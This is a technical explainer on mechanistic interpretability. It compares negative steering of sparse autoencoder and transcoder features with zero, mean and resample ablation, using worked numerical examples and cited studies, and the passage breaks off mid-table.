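# Negative steering of sparse features compared with zero, mean and resample ablation

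## Sparse features and how their activations are edited

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computation produces its outputs. Researchers often describe a language model's internal state as a sum of *features*, which are directions in the model's internal space that in many cases match something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or Polish surnames. Each feature has an *activation*, a number of zero or more that measures how strongly the feature is present at one point in the text. To learn what a feature does, researchers overwrite its activation while the model runs and see how the output changes. *Ablation* replaces the activation with zero, an average, or a value taken from another text. *Negative steering* replaces it with a negative number, which is stranger because the usual tools for measuring features never return negative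 numbers.

### The state that features describe

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) describe the standard way models process these tokens. The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes it through a series of layers. Within a layer, an attention sublayer brings in information from earlier token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network of artificial neurons) then processes each position on its own. Each sublayer adds its output to the vector it read. The running sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier sublayers is called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts this sum into logits, one score for each possible next token.

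The residual stream is a sum, so a researcher can add a vector to it at a middle layer, and every later sublayer will receive the altered sum as input.

Sparse features are an attempt at better units for such experiments than single neurons. A single neuron typically fires for many unrelated concepts, probably because a model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025, *circuit-tracer*).

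### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that researchers train on the states of the model they want to study. Its encoder turns a state into a list of activations, and its decoder tries to rebuild the state from that list. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by the company Anthropic, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Training penalises the distance between the rebuilt state and the real one. It also penalises the activations themselves, which pushes most of them to zero. The result is a decomposition of the state h:

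h = b + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ + e

Here b is a constant vector, zⱼ is the activation of feature j, and dⱼ is its *decoder direction*, the vector that the feature adds for each unit of activation. The last term, e, is the *reconstruction error*, the part of the state that the features do not reproduce. The equation always holds exactly because e includes whatever remains. This error need not be small. The autoencoders of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's states, which could leave up to 35% outside the features.

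A *transcoder* has the same two parts and a different job. It reads the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output. For an input x, Dunefsky and colleagues compute

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

predicted output = W_dec z + b_dec

where ReLU is a function that turns negative numbers into zero. Each row of the matrix W_enc is one feature's encoder vector, and each column of W_dec is one feature's decoder direction. Roughly, a feature fires to the extent that x points along its encoder vector, and then writes its decoder direction multiplied by its activation. An autoencoder redescribes a state, whereas a transcoder stands in for a piece of computation, so a researcher can follow influence from feature to feature without working through the MLP's neurons one by one. This seems to cost little in legibility. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random features of each kind without knowing which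 was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the autoencoder's.

The experiments that made negative steering prominent used a variant of the transcoder called the *cross-layer transcoder*. In the version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues trained at Anthropic (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025), each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate decoder direction for each. The predicted output of an MLP is the sum of the contributions from all features at or below its layer. Their largest dictionary for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the largest had 30 million features and an error of 21.7%.

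### Why activations stop at zero

For each feature, the encoder first computes a raw score, the *pre-activation*, which can be positive or negative. An activation function then converts this score into the activation. Hanna and colleagues use the same pair of equations for autoencoders and transcoders, and describe the activation function as "enforcing non-negativity". The common choices are ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK, which can be compared using four features with raw scores of −2, 0.4, 1.5 and 3.

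ReLU keeps the positive scores and gives 0, 0.4, 1.5 and 3. JumpReLU keeps only scores above a threshold θ, so with θ = 1 it gives 0, 0, 1.5 and 3. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, each feature has its own learned threshold. A threshold below zero could let negative scores through. The code in *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which introduced JumpReLU to sparse autoencoders, prevents this by storing the threshold as a logarithm, which keeps it positive. JumpReLU activations are therefore never negative, and they never fall between 0 and θ.

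TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, so k = 1 gives 0, 0, 0 and 3. On its own, it would pass a negative score whenever fewer than k scores were positive. *AbsTopK* (2025) notes that the original formulation adds a ReLU to prevent this. The paper also proposes an encoder that keeps the scores largest in absolute value, so that one feature can represent a concept and its opposite. Negative activations are normal in that encoder, but with ReLU, JumpReLU and standard TopK, the lowest possible activation is zero, which means that the feature is absent.

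Most features have zero activation on most tokens. In all three autoencoders of Templeton and colleagues, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. In the two large cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues, the averages were 88 of 10 million features and 235 of 30 million, or about one feature in a hundred thousand.

### Attribution graphs

To trace how a model gets from prompt to answer, Ameisen and colleagues draw an *attribution graph* of a single prompt, whose nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the reconstruction errors and the likely outputs. The edge from feature s to feature t has weight zₛ × wₛₜ, where zₛ is the source's activation and wₛₜ is fixed for that prompt. In the simplest case, with per-layer transcoders and both features at the same token, wₛₜ is the dot product of the source's decoder direction and the target's encoder vector. Ameisen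 and colleagues also include routes through attention, with the attention pattern frozen at its values for the prompt. When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph runs from features for the words Digital, Analytics and Group, through features that promote their initials, to features that promote "DAG". A group of features with similar roles, drawn as one node, is a *supernode*. The graph describes a *replacement model*, in which transcoder features take the place of the MLPs. Run on its own, the best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. Adding the errors back for one prompt and freezing the attention pattern makes the outputs agree exactly, but the original could still reach the same output by another mechanism. The graph is therefore a hypothesis about the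 original model, and Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath also treat it as one in a joint review by five research groups. Researchers can test it by changing a feature inside the original model and checking whether later features and outputs change as the graph predicts.

### Changing one activation

Such a test needs an edit that changes the chosen feature's contribution and leaves the rest of the state alone. The researcher runs the model up to the chosen layer, encodes the state, replaces one activation zⱼ with a new value zⱼ′, and adds the decoded difference to the original state:

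h′ = h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z) = h + (zⱼ′ − zⱼ)dⱼ

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) applies this formula to models that control robots, and *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) applies it to a vision model. *From Activation to Intervention* warns against the more obvious procedure of decoding the edited activations and passing the result directly to the model. Without any edits (z′ = z), the formula above returns h, but plain decoding returns h − e, which lacks everything the features missed. If the model then behaves differently after an edit, researchers can't tell how much of the difference comes from the feature and how much from the missing error.

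*Steering LLMs?* (2026), following Templeton and colleagues, computes the error first, *clamps* one activation to a fixed value, decodes, and adds the error back. This is algebraically the same edit as the first recipe, so findings from the two are comparable when both set the activation to the same value.

With a transcoder, the change goes into the MLP's output, not directly into the state the encoder read. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so the researcher must also choose which layers to edit. Ameisen and colleagues do this with a method they call constrained patching.

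Setting a feature to zero amounts to subtracting zⱼdⱼ from the residual stream. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) notes that this removes what the feature *writes*. The edit can therefore support or undermine a claim about what the feature does once it is active. A claim about which inputs activate the feature needs other evidence, whatever value the researcher sets the activation to.

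### Four baselines and one convention

The number that replaces the original activation is the *baseline*. Four kinds matter here:

- *Zero ablation* sets the activation to 0.
- *Mean ablation* sets it to the feature's average over a stated set of inputs.
- *Resample ablation* sets it to the value that the feature takes on another input.
- *Negative steering* sets it below 0, either by multiplying it by a negative factor or by clamping it to a fixed negative number.

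For multiplication, the *steering factor* M is the new activation divided by the old one. M = 1 leaves the feature unchanged, M = 0 is zero ablation, and M = −1 turns an activation of 4 into −4. Labels vary, even within a single work. Ameisen and colleagues describe their standard test as steering with a factor of −1, but in an appendix they seem to call the same setting an "inhibition factor of 1". Multiplication leaves an inactive feature at zero for every M, whereas a negative clamp makes the feature negative wherever the researcher applies it, including at tokens where the feature was absent.

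*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary baseline because it is not necessarily a neutral output for a model component. This objection is weaker for a sparse feature, whose encoder returns zero on almost every token. It still has some force because a feature that is rarely active in general may be active in nearly every prompt of the kind being studied.

Mean and resample ablation need a reference set, and choosing it is part of designing the experiment. In an early case, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), the experimenters ran the model on a sentence with one name changed, for instance "Bob" to "Vanessa", saved the feature activations, and used them to edit the run on the original sentence. Other experimenters draw replacement values at random from a pool of text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026)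 compares three rules for doing this. The first samples from all of a feature's recorded activations, including zeros. The second leaves zeros unchanged and replaces positive values with other positive values. The third does the same but samples only from similar token positions. All three are called resample ablation, but they affect an active feature differently. For a typical sparse feature, the first rule nearly always gives a zero, so its effect is close to zero ablation. The other two keep the feature active and change its strength.

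Baselines also differ in how far they move the state. At an active feature, M = −1 moves it twice as far as M = 0 along the same line, so a larger effect may only reflect a larger edit. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, show that strength alone can change the result of a comparison. They took feature values from a sentence with, for example, a plural subject, put them into a matching sentence with a singular one, and checked whether the model now preferred "are" to "is". On 304 new inputs to a Llama model, the swap computed from the encoder's own activations succeeded 175 times. They then repeated the test with an alternative set of activations that reconstructed the states at least as well. When they rescaled the new edit to match the original in total length, it failed on 11 of the 175 inputs where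 the original had succeeded and succeeded on one where the original had failed. When they rescaled it to shift the model's next-token probabilities by the same overall amount as the original, it gave the same result as the original on every input.

Changing the baseline can also undo a finding. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tests whether circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a particular task, work better on the range of inputs they came from. Under resample ablation they had a small advantage, which was statistically significant in every model. Under mean ablation the advantage was significant in none, and under zero ablation it vanished, with the direction reversed in two models. An experimenter who had tried only resample ablation would have reported specialised circuits. Negative steering adds a baseline that the encoder could never have produced, and conclusions drawn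 from it may also depend on the choice of baseline.

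## What each baseline does to the state and to later features

Editing a feature changes the model's state by the feature's decoder direction d times the *displacement*, the new activation minus the old one. Writing out the displacement for each baseline shows which experiments differ only in strength and which push the state in different directions. The worked examples below use made-up numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

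### One feature at one token

Let z be the feature's activation at some token, m its average over a reference set, z′ its value on another input, and −c the value of a negative clamp.

| Baseline | New activation | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −z |
| Mean | m | m − z |
| Resample | z′ | z′ − z |
| Multiple | Mz | (M − 1)z |
| Negative clamp | −c | −(c + z) |

For a given feature and token, all five edits add a multiple of the same vector d to the original state, so switching baselines changes only the size and sign of that multiple.

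Doses are harder to compare across features because the unit of activation is arbitrary. Doubling a feature's activations and halving its decoder direction leaves every contribution zd unchanged. This rescaling doesn't affect a multiple such as M = −1, but it makes a clamp to −5 half as strong. Guo, Li and Chen, in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), avoid the problem by multiplying each activation by the length of its decoder direction. Even then, a larger edit to the state doesn't always have a larger effect on the output. In one of their examples, Gemma-2-9B reads "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Zeroing one feature raised this to 0.403, while zeroing another moved the state four times as far but barely changed the probability.

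The effect of pushing the state along one decoder direction need not grow in proportion to the size of the push. Guo and colleagues used the gradient, which is the rate at which the output responds to a very small push, to predict the response to larger ones. They pushed the state both ways along each decoder direction and measured the average response per unit. When the push was as large as the feature's highest observed activation, the prediction had the right sign for nearly every pairing of feature and task. At five times that size, it was off by more than half in most cases. At a token where a feature is at its highest activation, zero ablation pushes the state by that activation, M = −1 by twice as much, and M = −4 by five times as much.

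Some effects hardly appear until the edit is large. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tested pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. For five features, the experimenters took the difference between the activation in a donor sentence and the activation in the original, multiplied it by a strength λ, and added it to the original activation. At λ = 1 this is ordinary resample ablation. At λ = 2, a feature that is absent from the donor goes from z to −z, exactly as with M = −1, and a feature that only the donor has goes to twice its donor value. An edit counted as a success if it changed the verb form that the model preferred and a control edit, from a sentence with a different irrelevant noun, did not.

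With one feature-selection method, the success rate in GPT-2 was 0% at λ = 0.5, 9% at λ = 1 and 49% at λ = 2. In Gemma-2-2B, the rates at the same values were 0.3%, 65% and 79%. At λ = 1 the five features look minor in GPT-2 and decisive in Gemma-2-2B, but at λ = 2 the gap between the models shrinks from 56 percentage points to 30.

A large negative factor also shrinks the other contributions to the state, because models rescale the state by its length before each sublayer reads it. Suppose the state has length 20 and one feature contributes 8 units in a direction perpendicular to the rest. Zero ablation shortens the state to about 18.3, which makes every other contribution about 9% larger after rescaling. With M = −1 the length is 20 again, because the edit reflects the state along d. With M = −5 the length is 44, and every other contribution shrinks to less than half its former size after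 rescaling. A strong negative factor can therefore change the output partly by weakening unrelated information. Ameisen and colleagues mention a conjecture that ordinary layers do something similar, writing new information at a larger magnitude so that the old information fades.

### Rare and frequent features

The gap between mean ablation and zero ablation depends on how often the feature is active. A feature that is active on 1% of the tokens in the reference set, with an average activation of 5 when active, has a mean of 0.05. At a token where z = 8, zero ablation gives a displacement of −8 and mean ablation gives −7.95. Resampling from all the recorded values, zeros included, gives −8 in 99% of draws and about −3 on average in the rest. Negative steering with M = −1 gives −16. For this feature, the three ablations are practically equivalent, while negative steering produces about twice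 the displacement.

A feature that is active on 60% of tokens, again with an average of 5 when active, has a mean of 3. Mean ablation therefore lowers an activation of 8 to 3, a displacement of only −5. Resampling gives a displacement of −8 in 40% of draws and about −3 on average in the others. Its average is also −5, but its effects can differ from those of mean ablation. If a later feature switches off only when the displacement is below −6, mean ablation never switches it off, while resampling does so in at least 40% of draws.

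Mean ablation can also strengthen the feature it is supposed to remove. The second feature's displacement is +1 at a token where z = 2 and +3 where the feature is absent. The displacements sum to zero over the reference set, so mean ablation removes a feature's variation but keeps its average. That average is close to zero for a rare feature, but it may account for most of a frequent feature's effect.

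Measurements on GPT-2 fit this arithmetic. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ranked features by the damage each ablation caused, then checked how many of the top 50 had a close match in a separately trained dictionary. The share was 5.5% for zero ablation and 4% for both mean ablation and resampling with zeros included. It was 83% and 87% for the two resampling rules that replace positive values only with other positive values. The first three rankings favoured features that are mostly active together on the 1.4% or so of tokens where the state is unusually large. Replacing one positive value with another presumably leaves most of such a feature's contribution in place, so the feature no longer ranks near the top.

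Rarity matters again when researchers average an effect over many prompts. Ablation makes a different edit on every prompt because the activation z varies, whereas *steering*, as Guo and colleagues use the term, adds the same vector each time. Suppose a feature is active on one prompt in ten, with z = 8. On that prompt, each unit of the feature adds 0.5 to the score of the right answer. On the other nine, the feature would not affect the score even if it were active. Zero ablation then lowers the score by 4 points on one prompt, or 0.4 on average. Subtracting 0.8 units on every prompt gives the same average displacement but lowers the score by only 0.04 on average. The difference comes from the covariance between how active the feature is and how strongly the model responds to it. Guo and colleagues show that for rarely active features this term can outweigh the product of the two averages.

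### Broad and narrow reference sets

A feature can be rare in one reference set and frequent in another. A feature for personal names might have a mean of 0.05 over general text and 7 over prompts that all contain names. At z = 8, the broad mean gives a displacement of −7.95, which removes almost all of the feature's activation. The narrow mean gives a displacement of −1, which removes only the difference between this prompt and a typical prompt of the same kind, so a null result would leave open whether the task needs the feature.

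Token position can have the same effect. If the feature always has an activation of 8 on the fifth token of a ten-token prompt and 0 elsewhere, its mean over all positions is 0.8, but its mean at the fifth position is 8. Replacing the feature with its mean at each position would leave it unchanged.

Both ways of narrowing the mean are common in work on whole components, such as attention heads. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* averages at each position over altered versions of the task's prompts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares an average over 20,000 ordinary task samples with an average over counterfactual ones. It also proposes a third constant, the one that harms the model's performance least. For a sparse feature, this constant could be negative, because its definition sets no lower bound.

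Resampling from a paired prompt is narrower still. If the prompts differ only in the name, a feature for "personal name" may have almost the same activation in both, so its displacement is near zero, while a feature for that particular name becomes inactive. This baseline is useful for studying how the model distinguishes two names, but not whether it needs to recognise names.

A reference set can also contain only cases where the feature should be active. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) clamped hazard-associated features to one or two times their mean over true-positive cases. At a token where such a feature is absent, this edit adds it at typical or double strength, so an edit described as using the "mean" can either suppress a feature or introduce it.

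Mean ablation can do more or less damage than zero ablation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation harsher for whole components of a language model. But in the image networks of *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), setting many units to their means did more damage than setting them to zero.

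### Multiplying and clamping

The result of a multiple depends on the activation it starts from and the result of a clamp doesn't, so the two forms of negative steering can differ widely in strength. The displacements for M = −1 and for a clamp to −5 compare as follows:

| Original activation | Displacement with M = −1 | Displacement with a clamp to −5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −16 | −13 |
| 1 | −2 | −6 |
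| 0 | 0 | −5 |

Clamping to −5 is equivalent to M = −0.625 at the first of these tokens and M = −5 at the second, but no multiple is equivalent to it at the third.

The clamp's displacement, −(c + z), is the sum of −z and −c, so a negative clamp is zero ablation plus a fixed push of −cd at every clamped token. In a prompt of 20 tokens with the feature active on one, M = −1 edits one token and the clamp edits all 20. At the other 19, the feature is inactive, so the clamp only adds −cd. If the output changes, the edits at those 19 tokens may be the cause, and the change would then be little evidence of what the feature was doing on this prompt. Clamping only where the feature is active would rule that out.

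### Several features at once

Edits to one feature all move the state along a single line, but edits to a group may not. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), zero ablation of a group means subtracting the sum of each feature's activation times its decoder direction. Multiplying every activation in the group by the same factor M subtracts 1 − M times that sum, so M = −1 moves the state twice as far as zero ablation in the same direction. Other baselines can also change the direction.

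Suppose three features have activations of 8, 4 and 0. Each has a mean of 3 over the reference set, and on the donor prompt their values are 0, 6 and 5. If their decoder directions are perpendicular and of equal length, the edits are:

| Baseline | Displacements | Angle to the zero-ablation edit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −8, −4, 0 | 0° |
| M = −1 | −16, −8, 0 | 0° |
| Clamp to −2 | −10, −6, −2 | 11° |
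| Mean | −5, −1, +3 | 34° |
| Resample | −8, +2, +5 | 50° |

Mean and resample ablation switch on the third feature, which was inactive on the prompt. If the model's answer then changes, the cause could equally be the activation of the third feature or the loss of the first. The same problem arises when a researcher edits one feature at several tokens, since the feature may be active at some and inactive at others.

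Small means can also add up. A mean of 0.05 is negligible for one rare feature, but testing whether a circuit is sufficient may involve ablating thousands of features outside it. With 1,000 inactive features and unit-length decoder directions, mean ablation adds a vector of length 1.6 if the directions are perpendicular and 50 if they all coincide, and real dictionaries fall between the two.

Features in a group may also partly cancel one another, in which case editing one alone does something quite unlike a weaker version of editing them all. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* contains a proof that a sparse autoencoder can rebuild a single direction v exactly in infinitely many ways, using features that point to either side of it. Suppose two features have activations of 8, and their decoder directions lie 60° to the left and right of v. Their sideways parts cancel and together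 they write 8v. The possible edits then leave the following in the state:

- Zeroing one feature leaves 4v and about 6.9 units sideways, where the original state had nothing.
- Setting one feature to −8 leaves no v at all and about 13.9 units sideways.
- Zeroing both leaves nothing.
- Setting both to −8 leaves −8v.

The experimenters tested whether such cancellation explains real damage. They took the 50 features whose individual removal hurt each model most and removed only the part of each contribution that was perpendicular to the state's dominant direction. In GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B, this reproduced 88–100% of the average damage. Much of the apparent importance of single features therefore probably came from breaking a cancellation. Multiplying one such feature by −1 creates twice the imbalance that removing it does.

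### A later feature with a threshold

The displacement affects the output only through the later parts of the model that respond to it. In the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, the edges into a later feature add up to its raw score, so a reader can follow an edit by hand.

Suppose feature A has an activation of 8 and a weight of 0.5 on a later feature B, so it contributes 4 to B's raw score. B also receives 3 from a near-duplicate of A, 2 from the reconstruction error and 1 from everything else, which brings its raw score to 10. B has a JumpReLU threshold of 1, so it is off when its raw score is below 1.

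Multiplying A's activation by M changes B's raw score to 6 + 4M. Zero ablation (M = 0) leaves the score at 6, well above B's threshold. M = −1 lowers it to 2, where B is still on, and M = −2 lowers it to −2, where B is off. B switches off at M = −1.25. An experimenter who checked only whether B stays on would find no effect at M = 0 or M = −1 and a complete effect at M = −2, although A naturally contributes 4 of the 10 points in B's raw score.

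Zeroing both A and its near-duplicate leaves B at 3. B stays on because the usual edit leaves the reconstruction error in place, and the error and the remaining sources together keep B above the threshold. Multiplying both features by a factor below about −0.29 switches B off.

Near-duplicates are common in practice. In the acronym graph, Ameisen and colleagues found three features active on the word "Digital", each responding to it in different letter cases and contexts, and all three pushed the same later features upward. The number of such features depends on the dictionary. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) studies pairs of autoencoders trained on the same layer from different random starting points. It allows for one feature in the first corresponding to several in the second, and so builds replacements from up to eight features. It uses ablation because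 it "has no strength to tune". This is an advantage over negative steering, which requires choosing M, but ablation still requires choosing which features to group. If one dictionary had a single feature contributing 7 to B and another split it into two features contributing 4 and 3, zeroing the single feature would leave B at 3, while zeroing only the feature that contributes 4 would leave B at 6.

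A negative factor can be useful here. Setting M = −0.75 on A alone brings B to 3, the same value as zeroing both A and its near-duplicate. In general, if A contributes a and the parts left unremoved contribute r, a factor of −r/a on A has the same effect on B as removing all of them. This gives some justification for using negative multiples to compensate for parts of a mechanism that the dictionary has split across features or missed. It may also explain why Ameisen and colleagues needed a large factor for one group in the acronym graph. The group that promotes a second letter "A" contained one feature, while the corresponding group for "D" contained six. Steering the "A" group with a factor of −1 had only a minor effect on the output, but a factor of −5 had a larger one. They also note that this group acts on the output indirectly, through another group, so the number of features is only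 part of the explanation.

The right factor differs from one later feature to the next, which weakens this justification. Suppose a feature D receives 4 from A, 0.5 from the near-duplicate and 3 from elsewhere. Zeroing both A and the near-duplicate would leave D at 3. The factor of −0.75 that worked for B would bring D's raw score down to 0.5, which is below a threshold of 1, so D would switch off when it should have stayed on. D needs a factor of −0.125 to stay at 3. No single value of M imitates the removal of the near-duplicate for both B and D. A researcher who knew the correct values would already know about the near-duplicate and could zero it directly.

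### Features that the edited feature inhibits

Many weights between features are negative. Suppose feature C receives 3 from other sources and −4 from feature A, so its raw score is −1 and it is off. Multiplying A's activation by M makes C's raw score 3 − 4M. Zero ablation (M = 0) raises the score to 3 and switches C on, which correctly shows that A was suppressing it. Negative steering with M = −1 raises the score to 7. The other sources still contribute 3, but A now contributes +4, which it could never do in an unedited run because its activation is never negative and its weight on C is negative. If C's raw score never exceeds 5 on ordinary text, the edit has pushed C beyond its natural range.

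Zero and negative values differ more sharply in a third case, where feature E also receives −4 from A but only 0.5 from elsewhere. Zero ablation leaves E at 0.5, below its threshold of 1, so E stays off whether A is present or absent. With M = −1, E's raw score is 4.5 and it switches on. An experimenter who saw this could easily conclude, wrongly, that A's presence had been keeping E off.

The activations of all three later features, for a range of values of A, are:

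| New activation of A | B | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (M = 1) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (mean of a frequent feature) | 7.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0 (M = 0) | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| −8 (M = −1) | 2 | 7 | 4.5 |
| −16 (M = −2) | 0 | 11 | 8.5 |
| −40 (M = −5) | 0 | 23 | 20.5 |

B can't fall below zero, so once it is off, making M more negative doesn't change it. C and E have no upper limit and keep rising by 4 for each unit that M decreases. Suppose that each unit of B adds one point to the model's score for an answer, and each unit of C subtracts one. At M = 0 the score falls by 7 points, of which C accounts for 3. At M = −5 it falls by 33, of which C accounts for 23, before counting E. As M becomes more negative, a larger share of the result comes from features that A was suppressing rather than those it was supporting.

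Inhibition of this kind occurs in real models. Ameisen and colleagues describe a circuit in which features for known people and things suppress "can't answer" features. Zeroing a known-entity feature removes the suppression, as an unfamiliar name might. Making the feature negative would also push the "can't answer" features upward, so the model might decline to answer more firmly than it would for any real unknown name. The refusal would support the claim that the link is inhibitory, but its strength would not reliably show how much the link matters in normal use.

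The affected features may also be missing from the attribution graph that the experiment is meant to test. By default, the graph shows only active features, so it would omit C and E. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active, which would find C but not E. There may be many features like E, because in a dictionary of millions, two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them, which Ameisen and colleagues call *interference*. These weights have no effect while A is absent, and while A is active the negative ones only suppress features that were already inactive. Reversing A's sign makes all of these negative weights push their target features toward activation at once.

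These sums are exact only if the attention pattern and the rescaling of the state stay fixed and the intermediate features don't react. In a real model, other features may dampen or amplify the edit. When Ameisen and colleagues applied the same small disturbance to their replacement model and the original, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later (1 would mean the same direction), and the agreement declined over further layers. It is therefore better to measure overshoot than to calculate it. An experimenter can record the later features during the edited run, including those that were inactive at the start, and compare each with its highest activation on ordinary text.

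## In what sense a negative activation is off-distribution

The usual worry about negative steering is that it takes the model *off-distribution*, away from anything that ordinary inputs produce. That worry can mean three different things:

- *Out of range*: the encoder could never return the new activation.
- *Unnatural state*: the edited state is unlike the states that ordinary inputs produce.
- *Unnatural response*: later layers do something they never do on ordinary inputs.

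With a standard encoder, every negative activation is out of range by definition. Only experiments can show whether the state or the response is unnatural, and the answer varies by feature.

### The encoder's range

An activation can be outside the encoder's range without making much difference to the model. Mean ablation can set a rare feature to 0.05, as in the earlier example, and a JumpReLU encoder with a threshold of 1 cannot return either 0.05 or −5. But setting the feature to 0.05 leaves the model in almost the same state as setting it to zero, so we would not expect the model's behavior to differ.

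The range also depends on the dictionary. In the signed dictionary of *AbsTopK*, one feature is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. Multiplying its activation by −1 gives a value that the encoder returns on ordinary text. A standard dictionary for the same model has to represent the two ends of this axis with separate features that have opposite decoder directions, or miss one end. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes this splitting as a common workaround and proposes an encoder with learned thresholds on both sides of zero. The language model is the same whichever dictionary is trained on it, so an out-of-range value can't by itself show that the model is in an unusual state. An in-range value doesn't show that the state is ordinary either, because a signed encoder could in principle return −5 for a feature that has only ever been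 positive.

It is unclear whether signed activations describe models better overall. *AbsTopK* found that the AbsTopK method had lower reconstruction error than TopK and JumpReLU at most levels of sparsity on four language models. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that AbsTopK had higher error than TopK on the language model Pythia-160M and the vision model DINOv2, and suggests that differences in training may explain the conflict. Signed activations seem to improve steering only slightly. In one comparison on Qwen3-4B, steering raised a safety score from 17.0 to 81.3 with a signed dictionary, 79.1 with JumpReLU and 78.2 with TopK.

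### What an activation of zero hides

A feature's activation is 0 whether its raw score is −0.1 or −40. Natural states where the feature is inactive can therefore vary widely along its direction, because other features write partly against it. Suppose a feature is active at 8, and its raw scores on tokens where it is inactive range from 0 down to −20. If the edit M = −1 brings the raw score to −8, that is well within the range. This makes the edited state less likely to be off-distribution, but doesn't rule it out. In a natural state, a score of −8 comes from other features, which also change the state in other directions, and the edit doesn't make those changes.

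*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) gives an example from a Gemma 2 2B autoencoder, feature 4888. On random text, the model's states were on average strongly negative along this feature's direction. The encoder added a constant of 86.2 to compensate, which left the feature's activation close to zero. For an input vector of all zeros, the encoder returned an activation of 89. A zero component along this direction is therefore more unusual for the model than a large negative one.

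For some features, the dictionary contains another feature that represents nearly the opposite direction. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports that many features active on more than 10% of tokens come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder vectors and nearly opposite decoder directions. The researchers multiplied the cosine similarity of two features' encoder vectors by that of their decoder directions, and scored each feature by its highest product with any other feature. Most features active on over 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, where 1 means exactly opposite. The pattern appeared in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, with both TopK and JumpReLU. If one member of such a pair is active at 8 and a researcher multiplies its activation by −1, the result is close to a state with the other member active at 8, which may be ordinary for the model.

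Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, explains why the pairs form. Consider the optimal dictionary with non-negative activations for a single quantity that varies along one line. If the quantity is at its lowest value more than half the time, the dictionary uses one feature (when the sparsity penalty is weak). Otherwise it uses two opposed features and never needs a third. Dorrell also notes that the pairs disappear with an encoder that allows signed activations. In the one-feature case, a negative activation represents a value below the lowest one found in natural data. This suggests looking for an opposed partner as a rough check before negative steering. A missing partner is only weak evidence that the negative side is empty, because the dictionary may have left data on that side in its reconstruction error.

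Even a feature's natural opposite may mean different things in different texts. Sun and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B along opposed pairs of features. They removed whatever the state contained along both directions, then added one member of the pair at twice its earlier activation in the same text. Another language model judged which member's examples the continuation resembled. For several pairs in the middle layers, steering reliably moved the continuation towards the chosen member's topic. But one pair contrasted facts about a casino with the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare with a press conference in another. The judge found 4% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 71% when they came from other texts. For such a feature, negative steering may produce a natural state without showing what the feature's opposite is in general.

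### Negative changes and negative activations

Mayne and colleagues also found negative coefficients that seemed meaningful. They built a steering vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, from 340 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair ended with an answer showing the behaviour, and the other with an answer that did not. The vector was the average difference between the model's states on the two prompts. Of the features active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without the behaviour, so the vector should have had negative coefficients for about half of them. The autoencoder could only return zero for these features, which made them look irrelevant.

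This is good evidence that negative *changes* are ordinary, but weaker evidence that negative *activations* are. If a feature is at 8 in one state and 0 in another, the difference is −8, but neither state has a negative activation. Adding the steering vector to a state where the feature is at 8 would bring it to 0. Adding it where the feature is already at 0 would bring it to −8, and the pairs of prompts give no evidence about whether that state is natural.

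### Re-encoding the edited state

A researcher can examine an edited state by passing it through the encoder again. The encoder will never return the negative number they put in, and its actual output depends on the rest of the dictionary.

Suppose a ReLU autoencoder has a feature A with an activation of 8 and a decoder direction of length 1. Suppose also that moving the state by one unit along this direction changes A's raw score by one. The reconstruction error has length 6 and is perpendicular to A's direction. The result of re-encoding then depends on whether A has an exactly opposed partner, P:

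| Edit | A after re-encoding | P, if it exists | Error length with P | Error length without P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
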